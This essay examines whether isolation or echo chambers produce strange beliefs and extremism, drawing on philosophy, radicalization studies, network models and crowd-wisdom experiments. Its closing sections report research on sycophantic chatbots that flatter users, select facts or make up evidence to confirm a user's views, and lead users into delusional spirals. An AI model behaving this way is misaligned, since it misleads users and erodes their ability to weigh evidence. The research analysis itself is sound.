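Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, helps to separate the possible explanations. He was a university professor who became famous for defending common sense, and his followers kept his school going for two generations, so he was neither isolated nor dependent on shocking people for attention. Yet Schwitzgebel points out that Reid thought vegetables have immaterial souls, and that physical objects have no causal power of their own and can't even hold their shape without the regular intervention of immaterial beings. Reid knew that ordinary people would disagree with him about causation.

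Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, and mathematicians all over Europe adopted it because they could work through the same problems and compare answers. Hardly anyone adopted his metaphysical theory of monads in the form he gave it. He had the same temperament, correspondents and desire for recognition in both subjects, but other people could readily check his results only in mathematics.

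These cases suggest that strange philosophical systems result more from the nature of philosophy than from isolation. The reward for originality probably matters too, because it encourages philosophers to take different positions from each other and affects which systems we remember. Scientists also compete to say something new, but Schroeder reports Collins's explanation that research technologies let them settle disputes and move on, which philosophers can seldom do.

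Isolation could still make philosophers more confident in their systems, or slower to abandon them. Neither Collins nor the PhilPapers survey measured this, and Hume's experience suggests that isolation has the opposite effect on some people.

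## Do people radicalize alone or in echo chambers?

People blame isolation for political violence as well as for odd theories. In 2024 a 17-year-old stabbed 11 children and two adults at a dance class in Southport, England, and three girls died. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, warned of violence by "loners, misfits, and young men in their bedrooms". He added, in a passage that *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* quotes, that these young men were finding all manner of material online. Someone alone in a bedroom may hear from hundreds of people who agree with him, so many people blame extremism on echo chambers instead of isolation.

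### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that people now use the term "echo chamber" for two different problems. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), he calls one of these an "epistemic bubble", a social network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. He imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable, and they would keep him informed about opera, but he might not hear that his country was sliding into fascism.

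In an echo chamber, by contrast, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. People have to accept certain core beliefs to belong, and those beliefs include reasons to think outsiders are dishonest or unreliable.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble has no particular reason to dismiss an outsider, so hearing the missing facts or arguments can be enough. In an echo chamber, the same facts may do nothing or even strengthen the belief. Nguyen borrows an explanation from the philosopher Endre Begby, who points out that a leader can warn followers in advance that outsiders will deny the truth.

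Suppose a follower is 90 percent sure of the leader's theory, and then an expert denies it. If the follower thinks experts deny 95 percent of false theories of this kind but only 20 percent of true ones, the follower's confidence should fall to about 65 percent. A second, independent denial should bring it below 30 percent. But if the leader has persuaded the follower that experts would always deny this theory, even if it were true, the first denial should instead raise their confidence very slightly, to 90.5 percent. Nguyen says the leader's fulfilled prediction gives followers some reason to trust the leader more, though in this example the reason is tiny because experts would probably have denied the theory anyway. The main damage is that followers no longer treat expert disagreement as evidence against the theory.

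Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that powerful Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, who belonged to an online forum whose members believed this, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate. He found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other members concluded that he was a paid actor. Welch had believed the theory too, but he accepted what he saw for himself, while the others had only his word and could explain it away.

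If distrust is the problem, the remedy is to rebuild trust. Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi, was a rising star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college, almost everyone shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, kept inviting Black to his Shabbat dinners. Black had met plenty of disagreement before those dinners without leaving the movement, but slowly came to trust Stevenson, left, and spent years rebuilding a worldview. We can't tell from one case how often this works, and the shunning may have contributed too.

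Distrust can also be justified. Nguyen points out that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the Nazis' rise would have been right to think that most people were trying to undermine his true beliefs. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem and people should try to escape them. That advice is hard to follow, because a person's reasons for distrusting outsiders can seem just as good when they are false.

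A person may be able to form an echo chamber alone. Bob Berenz, the electrician who rejected relativity, had no movement supporting him, but he still discounted physicists' objections because they came from physicists. An agreeable chatbot could reinforce the beliefs of someone like him without adding any independent evidence.

### When like-minded people talk

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who lean the same way on a subject often lean further that way after discussing it together, an effect called group polarization. Brauer (1995) describes an experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) in which French students began with a favorable view of Charles de Gaulle and an unfavorable view of Americans, and held both views more strongly after discussion.

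Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found the same with 63 Colorado citizens. People from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss affirmative action, climate change and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

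That doesn't necessarily mean they reasoned badly. Suppose five people each start out undecided about whether a new road will reduce traffic, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that makes them 70 percent sure that it will. They meet and compare notes. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

Each of them should now be almost 99 percent sure, although nobody arrived more than 70 percent sure. But if all five had read the same newspaper article, they should leave as confident as they came. If they count the article five times, they have drifted. Nguyen makes this point with Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads copy after copy of the same newspaper and grows more certain each time.

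People seldom know how independent their friends' opinions are, and they may have chosen those friends for agreeing with them. Nguyen gives the example of a man who believes in the Paleo diet and surrounds himself with people he trusts because they believe in it too. Their agreement should barely affect his confidence, even if each reached the belief separately, because he would have left out anyone who disagreed.

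But talking to like-minded people doesn't always make opinions more extreme. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) randomly assigned people to discuss immigration either in like-minded groups or in groups with equal numbers from each side. All groups followed norms meant to encourage careful deliberation. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when everyone in their group had started out opposed, and people learned about as much in both kinds of group. In the experiment reported in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Discussion moved their decisions towards a fair split rather than the extremes.

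Evidence can matter as much as the mix of people. Colorado Politics (2026) describes discussions organized by political scientist James Fishkin in which Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent. Many had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, but learned that the immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Deportation is partly a question of values, so lower support isn't necessarily more accurate. But some of the Republicans' reasons were factual claims they could check, and a group whose members all share a mistaken belief is unlikely to check it unprompted.

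### Lone attackers and the people around them

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, found that they regularly took part in activities with a wider pressure group, social movement or terrorist organization, even though "lone wolves" seem to be the clearest case of people who radicalize alone. Many were socially isolated, but they fit no single profile. Their attacks were rarely sudden, and other people generally knew beforehand about their grievances, extremist views or violent intentions.

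The Forensic Panel reports that 37 percent of lone actors lived alone while planning or carrying out their attack, and that in 58 percent of cases other people knew specific details of their research, planning or preparation. JISS (2025), an Israeli security institute, reports that 64 percent had family or friends who knew of their plans.

*End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) suggests dropping the "lone wolf" category. The researchers collected 125 cases of lone actors, which they believe are nearly all of those in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015. Seventy-eight percent had encountered outside encouragement or justification for violence. Eighty-six percent had told others about their convictions, and 58 percent had given signs that they intended violence, often months or years ahead. Just under a third had practical help, as Timothy McVeigh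 had from Terry Nichols before the Oklahoma City bombing.

Several attackers seem to have ended up alone after their beliefs had formed. Mohammed Bouyeri, who murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, had been a central figure in a jihadist group. Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested over a suspected plot to attack parliament, tried to recruit a cell and failed. Schuurman and colleagues say that many such people have poor social skills, mental health problems or contempt for possible partners, so they end up planning alone whether they want to or not. Anders Breivik in Norway and Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", really were solitary, but the researchers consider them exceptions.

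Most attackers also did not get their ideology only from the internet. Plotters commonly combine online contacts with meetings in person, and Gill, in *Lone-actor terrorism*, calls "online radicalisation" a misnomer.

These figures show how many attackers told someone what they believed, but not how many listeners objected or whether the attackers took any notice. A man who tells his colleagues that violence is justified, and gets an embarrassed silence, counts as having communicated his convictions, though he may still be reasoning alone.

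The figures also lack a comparison with people who had the same grievances but never attacked anyone. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the general public. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job, and less likely to have children. But most of the public never held extreme views, so the comparison doesn't show whether contact with radicals turns a grievance into an extreme belief.

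Mental illness could contribute to both the beliefs and the solitude. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* cites a comparison of 119 lone actors with 448 terrorists who acted in groups, in which past mental illness was 13.5 times as likely among the lone actors. Groups may turn such people away, so illness might explain why someone acts alone without explaining what he believes. The same paper examines a shooting at Aarhus University in Denmark. Other people had rejected the gunman since childhood, and he had a grandiose personality and brooded on violent fantasies. Such brooding might radicalize someone without other people's influence, as Lu's guessing experiments suggest, but we can't tell from the available records how much it contributed compared with his depression and other troubles.

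### Fewer posts from people who agree

If hearing from like-minded people makes people more extreme, then hearing from them less should make people more moderate. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 23,377 American Facebook users during the 2020 presidential election. The team included researchers from Facebook's owner, Meta, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

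For three months, the researchers pushed posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the users. Such posts made up 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the other half. Most of the posts that replaced them came from sources without a clear political leaning. Posts from sources with opposing politics rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent.

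There was no detectable change in any of the eight main measures of attitude, which included hostility between the parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from one group would score higher than one from the other about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

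This is strong evidence that changing the feed would not quickly make the average user less extreme, but the experiment had limits. Political posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median American user saw, and most users had been on Facebook for years. Adding agreeable posts might also do more harm than removing them does good, but for ethical reasons the researchers chose not to test adding them.

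Harm to a few users might also not show up in the average. If one user in a hundred had become less extreme by one standard deviation, the group's average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for even this study to detect. The researchers looked for stronger effects in many subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and found none. But about a fifth of American users, nearly 48 million people, got more than 75 percent of their posts from like-minded sources, and a tiny fraction of them would be enough to form a violent movement.

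The Facebook experiment tested what Nguyen calls bubbles rather than echo chambers, because it changed which posts people saw, not whom they trusted. He had earlier objected on the same grounds to researchers who found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers don't exist, since people can read a newspaper every day without believing it. Users who saw fewer like-minded posts in the experiment became more likely to react to the ones they did see, and less likely to react to any given post from the other side.

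*Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) reports that systematic reviews found many different definitions of bubbles and echo chambers, and sometimes no definition at all, so some findings can't be compared.

### From loneliness to a group

The long-running Norwegian survey by Bierwiaczonek and colleagues is some of the best evidence that having too little company leads to strange beliefs. People who were lonely as teenagers, or who grew lonelier over time, tended to have a more conspiratorial outlook in midlife. Both links remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, parents' education, political orientation, depression and anxiety, although controlling for depression and anxiety reduced the coefficient for growing loneliness from 0.17 to 0.11.

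The two measures of loneliness together account for only about 2 percent of the variation in conspiratorial outlook, calculated from the published coefficients. The study did not measure that outlook in 1992, so it can't show whether the loneliness or the outlook came first. Norwegians tend to trust their institutions and report little loneliness, so the result may differ elsewhere.

Even if loneliness contributes, it may do so by leading people to join a group. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues suggest that lonely people might join conspiracy communities, which are easy to find online, for company and a sense of identity. They acknowledge that other research links loneliness to withdrawal. Bertlich and colleagues found that changes in loneliness didn't predict later changes in conspiracy belief. They also cite interviews with 15 former believers, who felt more isolated when they first became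 involved with conspiracy theories and again when they left the community.

Being shut out may matter more than feeling lonely. In the experiment by Jolley and colleagues, remembering a lonely time didn't raise conspiracy belief, but Bertlich and colleagues cite another experiment in which being deliberately excluded did. Someone who has just been excluded has some real evidence that people are against him, but he may then overestimate how many are.

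### No company or only agreeable company?

Talking only with people who agree seems to do more harm than talking with no one, at least for political extremism. In several experiments, discussion made like-minded people more extreme. Most lone attackers had found encouragement from others. Loneliness is only weakly linked to conspiracy belief, and in the study best suited to detect an effect, becoming lonelier didn't lead to more belief.

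But none of these studies directly compared people who were alone with people in echo chambers. The evidence on attackers is also partly about what makes people act, and a person can need encouragement to commit violence but not to form a belief. Political movements offer their members a ready-made set of beliefs, whereas a crank has to work out a theory of matter for himself. Loneliness could matter more for beliefs people work out themselves, which surveys about conspiracies don't measure.

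Agreement alone doesn't seem enough to cause the harm either. The Finnish groups opposed to immigration began in agreement, yet became more tolerant under norms that encouraged careful deliberation. A lonely person might be better off joining a group like that than staying at home. The greater danger is a group that welcomes him and teaches him to distrust everyone else, because he could then lose his only friends by changing his mind.

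## When does working alone improve thinking?

In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients whose biopsies he had examined. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria cause ulcers, but after Palmer's study most researchers dropped the idea. But his stain showed the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in a human stomach in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

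Nobody seems to have behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and researchers believed it. Because so many of them had read it, hardly anyone kept looking for the bacterium. A few people who had never heard of Palmer might have found the bacterium sooner.

### Researchers who hear too much

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a simple model to explain how a well-informed group can go wrong. Four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only the last two try the new one.

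Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers get disappointing results. Each result this poor has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts at 66 percent, or odds of 1.94 to 1. Her own result lowers her to 56 percent, and with only that evidence she would keep using the new treatment. If she also hears about her colleague's result, she falls to 46 percent and stops. The other three are even more doubtful, so nobody uses the new treatment, no further evidence about it arrives, and the group never returns to it. If the new treatment is better, both researchers get results this poor 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

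Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups that repeated this choice over many rounds. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbors' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, though they took much longer. Unlucky results reached only a researcher's neighbors, so somebody was usually still testing the new treatment when better results came in.

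This argument supports having few links rather than none. A researcher with no links who initially prefers the old treatment will use it forever and learn nothing about the new one. Zollman spread the starting beliefs evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so this would happen to half of all isolated researchers, and some of the rest would abandon the new treatment after unlucky results. The simulated researchers also get real test results and have no myside bias, which makes them very different from someone working out a private cosmology.

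The benefit of having few links also depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that with ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of few links shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

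The advantage of sparse links also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, sparsely linked groups always found the better treatment, while fully linked groups found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the sparsely linked groups took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully linked groups. If each round lasted a month, that would be about 165 years compared with 20 months.

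Rosenstock and colleagues point out that there are better remedies than ignoring good data. While everyone still shares results, researchers can demand more evidence before they drop a theory, or some of them can keep testing the option that looks worse. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared several remedies and found that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

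Experiments with people give the idea some support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several in which groups searching for the best solution to a hard problem sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work. He agrees that variety has little value when a problem is easy. Many questions people reflect on alone are hard, but they rarely come with the steady test results that let a slow group eventually find the answer.

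### Why crowds need independent guesses

Working separately also helps a group when someone wants to combine its members' opinions. Suppose 25 people guess the length of a river, and each is typically off by 10 kilometers. If they are as likely to guess too high as too low and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only 10/√25 = 2 kilometers. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

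error of the average = 10 × √((1 + 24*r*) / 25)

With a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7.2 kilometers, which is slightly worse than the average of two independent guesses. Adding people hardly helps, because the average of even a million such guesses would be off by about 7.1 kilometers.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see each other's guesses. The researchers split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for coming close. Between answers, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's guesses for others, and nothing for the rest.

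When students could see other students' guesses, their own guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of guesses, which made the group a worse guide for an outsider.

The Zurich students must have become more accurate as individuals, on average, after seeing other people's guesses, because the diversity of their guesses fell and their group error did not rise. With squared errors, the group's error always equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose two people guess 150 and 250, and the right answer is 198. Their average is 200, so the group's squared error is 4. Their individual squared errors average 2,504, and the diversity is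 2,500. If they compare notes and move to 190 and 210, the group's average is still 200, but their individual squared errors now average 104. Seeing other people's guesses may therefore help a person get closer to the right answer, but anyone who wants to learn from a group should ask its members before they have talked.

Feedback about other people's estimates or arguments can also improve accuracy, according to earlier work cited in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015). Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* describes an online experiment in which group estimates improved in decentralized networks and got worse in centralized ones, where a few people have much more influence than the rest.

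Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether social influence helps a group depends on its members' first guesses. Groups were more likely to improve when those guesses included a few extremely high ones. Such guesses can make a simple average far too high. In Zurich, the students' first guesses about murders averaged 838, but the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and came to 174.

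Even people who reason perfectly can lose the benefit of independence. Zollman imagines a bag with more marbles of one color than the other. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which color they think is more common. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels or outweighs your draw, so you say "red" too. People after you reason the same way, and the group can settle on the wrong color even if most of the marbles they drew were the other color.

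### Pursuing an idea that will probably fail

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can gain when some of its members pursue unlikely ideas. Suppose ten researchers have a 60 percent chance of curing a disease if they all take the most promising approach. If only eight take it, their chance is 58 percent, and the other two can try another approach with a 14 percent chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.42 × 0.86, or about 64 percent.

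Ambition alone may produce this split. If everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to get the credit, each of the ten has a 6 percent chance of credit while they all work together, and the two who leave for the long shot have a 7 percent chance each.

A researcher can pursue a long shot without believing anything strange, since they can agree with everyone else that it will probably fail. But in practice, few people would spend ten years on an idea they gave a 14 percent chance, so a community may depend on some members being overconfident. Zollman lists unreasonably strong opinions and confirmation bias among the things that can keep simulated groups exploring alternatives. But when simulated researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree on the better option. The community also benefits only if somebody eventually tests the unlikely idea, which is why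 Jim Carter's decades of work with smoke rings did little for physics.

Andrew Wiles may be the best example of the benefits of working alone. In 1986 Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, began trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 300 years, and many thought his approach was hopeless. He worked in near-total secrecy for seven years, which spared him distractions, competitors and discouraging advice. Towards the end he told a colleague, Nick Katz, who went through a crucial part of the argument with him and found nothing wrong.

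Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. Reviewers then checked the manuscript line by line. Within about two months, Katz asked about that same part, and Wiles could not answer because the proof had a gap. Wiles tried for months to close it alone, then brought in his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, Wiles found a way around the gap.

Wiles worked alone for years, but he was not a lone reasoner in the sense used here. He knew what other experts would demand of a proof, and when one of them found a hole in his, he accepted it. The angle trisectors who wrote to Dudley had also spent years on a famous problem, but they answered objections with longer proofs. We should still be careful about recommending Wiles's method, because nobody has counted the mathematicians who worked in secret for seven years without getting a result.

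### When everyone asks the same AI

An AI that millions of people consult could make their ideas less independent even if they never talk to each other. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had people write very short stories and suggest explanations for strange events. (This Nguyen is not the philosopher who wrote about echo chambers.) Some people worked alone, some finished an AI's draft, and some gave their own draft to the AI to finish. The researchers also collected answers written entirely by the AI, to represent users who copy its answers.

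Using the AI generally improved the quality of answers but made them more alike, most of all when users copied from it. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. The AI suggested a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

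Such a change could be hard to notice at first. If 10 percent of people use the AI, both people will be users in only 1 percent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 81 percent of pairs if 90 percent of people use it.

What people use the AI for also matters. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some had no AI, some got ideas from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used the AI only to help explain it. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the others in its group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

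| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike only when the AI supplied the ideas. But when the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the work of writers who had help only with explaining also became more alike, so the AI seems to have standardized their wording but not their ideas. Dong and Yakura also told AI models to write as each participant, using details of that person's background. This was a poor substitute for asking many people, because even the most varied model reached only about 75 percent of the diversity of the people who had no AI.

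Much of the other evidence is less direct. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than people's in all five datasets, but people who use AI can change or reject its suggestions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts that found AI made writing more uniform without changing its core content.

Stories, metaphors and wording also differ from beliefs. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites research in which AI writing help steered people towards viewpoints that the model's output favored. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that because most users rely on a few models, an update to one could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. This is plausible, but they have no data on whether it has happened.

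People may also become more alike because they have all learned the truth, for example by looking up the river in the same good atlas. But a group's average guess can get worse even when each member's guess gets better. Suppose an AI halves each person's typical error about the river, from 10 kilometers to 5, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.5 because they all asked the same model. The average of 25 guesses would then be off by about 3.6 kilometers, compared with 2 when they worked separately. Each person would still have a good reason to use the AI. The metaphor writers faced a similar conflict, since judges rated those who got ideas from the AI as more creative.

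People may avoid some of this loss by thinking before they ask the AI. Dong and Yakura cite experiments in which this order preserved more original ideas than starting with the AI did.

An AI reflection partner can fail by letting users drift into strange beliefs or by making everyone think alike, and a crude remedy for one problem can cause the other. An AI that agrees with every user does nothing to stop them drifting in different directions. One that pulls everyone towards the standard view would stop most of that drift, but it would also hold back people who were right to leave it, as correction did in the toy model of drift.

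## How does an agreeable chatbot move a user's beliefs?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

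Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or validate a user regardless of the evidence. Someone who thinks with a sycophantic chatbot hears few more objections than they would alone, and also gets what looks like independent support.

### Why training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to give replies that people like. They often do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample replies and the model learns to write ones that would get high ratings. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that people tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe. If raters reward agreement, the model learns to agree, whether or not that helps anyone in the long run.

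A slight preference among raters can make a model much more agreeable. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an agreeable reply or an accurate but unwelcome one, and raters prefer the agreeable reply 55 percent of the time. In the standard mathematical version of this training, the agreeable reply scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of that reply by *e*^(0.2/β), where β sets how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, and the model gives the agreeable reply 88 percent of the time.

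People seem to prefer sycophantic replies. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated them about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones. Training chatbots for warmth may also make them more sycophantic. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate false beliefs.

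A chatbot might agree with users even if the people rating its answers had no bias toward agreement. Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support that idea. A model trained to predict text may also continue the story a user has begun, because that is the most likely continuation.

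### How agreement can mislead a rational user

It would be easy to blame users for believing a flatterer. But Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed that sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. They simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts out 50 percent sure. In the simulations the claim is always true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

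1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 30 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30 percent of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two news headlines.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is being impartial, it picks at random and reports truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
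4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the chance that the chatbot is sycophantic in a given round. Chandra and colleagues put it at roughly 50 to 70 percent for leading models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. That may be too high for this purpose, because Batista and Griffiths report that the models in those tests gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases.

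Each piece of evidence is weak. It favors the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5, and these chances would be reversed if the falsehood were true. Evidence for the falsehood is therefore 1.5 times as likely in a world where the falsehood is true, so each such piece multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5:

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

Each piece of evidence for the truth divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. If she has heard 12 more pieces for the falsehood than for the truth, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, so she is 99.2 percent sure of the falsehood. With 11 more, she would be just under 99 percent sure.

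Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic" delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, because the chance that honest evidence would ever put the falsehood 12 pieces ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. In 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even at a rate of 10 percent. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users spiraled.

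The other half became just as sure of the truth, because the chatbot had no position of its own. If a user happened to voice the falsehood a few times early on, the chatbot supported it, so she voiced it more often and got more support. This resembles the toy model of drift with reinforcement, where small chance differences early on made identical thinkers drift in opposite directions.

Made-up evidence causes some of the harm on its own. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user thought. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate they tested.

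### Why truthfulness is not enough

A chatbot that reports only true facts can still be sycophantic by choosing the ones that support the user's view, so stopping chatbots from making things up would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a user says vaccines are dangerous. One of the day's two headlines reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot would tell her about the allergic reaction.

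When the user states the falsehood, a truthful sycophant can support it unless both pieces of evidence favor the truth, so it can do this 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the truth, the chatbot reports evidence for the falsehood only if both pieces favor the falsehood, which happens 16 percent of the time (0.4²).

| Chatbot | Chance of evidence for the falsehood when the user voices the falsehood | Chance when she voices the truth |
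|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, but truthful | 64% | 16% |
| Always sycophantic, free to make things up | 100% | 0% |

A truthful sycophant helps some users and harms others. If it is always sycophantic, a user who is less than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood will on average move back towards the truth, because she still voices the truth often enough. A user who is more than 71 percent sure will on average become surer. Among users who start out 50 percent sure, about 15 percent would spiral. That is fewer than the half misled by a chatbot that can make things up, but about 20 times as many as an impartial chatbot would mislead.

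### Why warning users is not enough

Companies could also warn people that chatbots may be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues simulated a warned user who understands exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but doesn't know its sycophancy rate. She first treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the rate and the claim together.

Warnings made spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate but didn't eliminate them. At rates between 10 and 50 percent, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At 60 percent and above, they became less common again because the user noticed that the chatbot nearly always agreed with her and stopped trusting it.

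Even with both remedies, a truthful chatbot and a warned user, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates of 20 percent and above. A truthful sycophant misled warned users more effectively than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

The table helps explain this. A user who keeps voicing the falsehood gets support for it 64 percent of the time from a chatbot that is truthful but always sycophantic. If the falsehood were true, an impartial chatbot would support it 60 percent of the time. She would need nearly 600 replies to clearly distinguish a gap that small from chance. She could find out which case she was in much faster by arguing the other side for a while, since the sycophantic chatbot's support for the falsehood would then drop to 16 percent.

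Real users don't always act on their suspicions. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy, but Chandra and colleagues say both men kept spiraling. The paper also cites research in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more skeptical, while others thought it was fine or even liked it.

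### What the model leaves out

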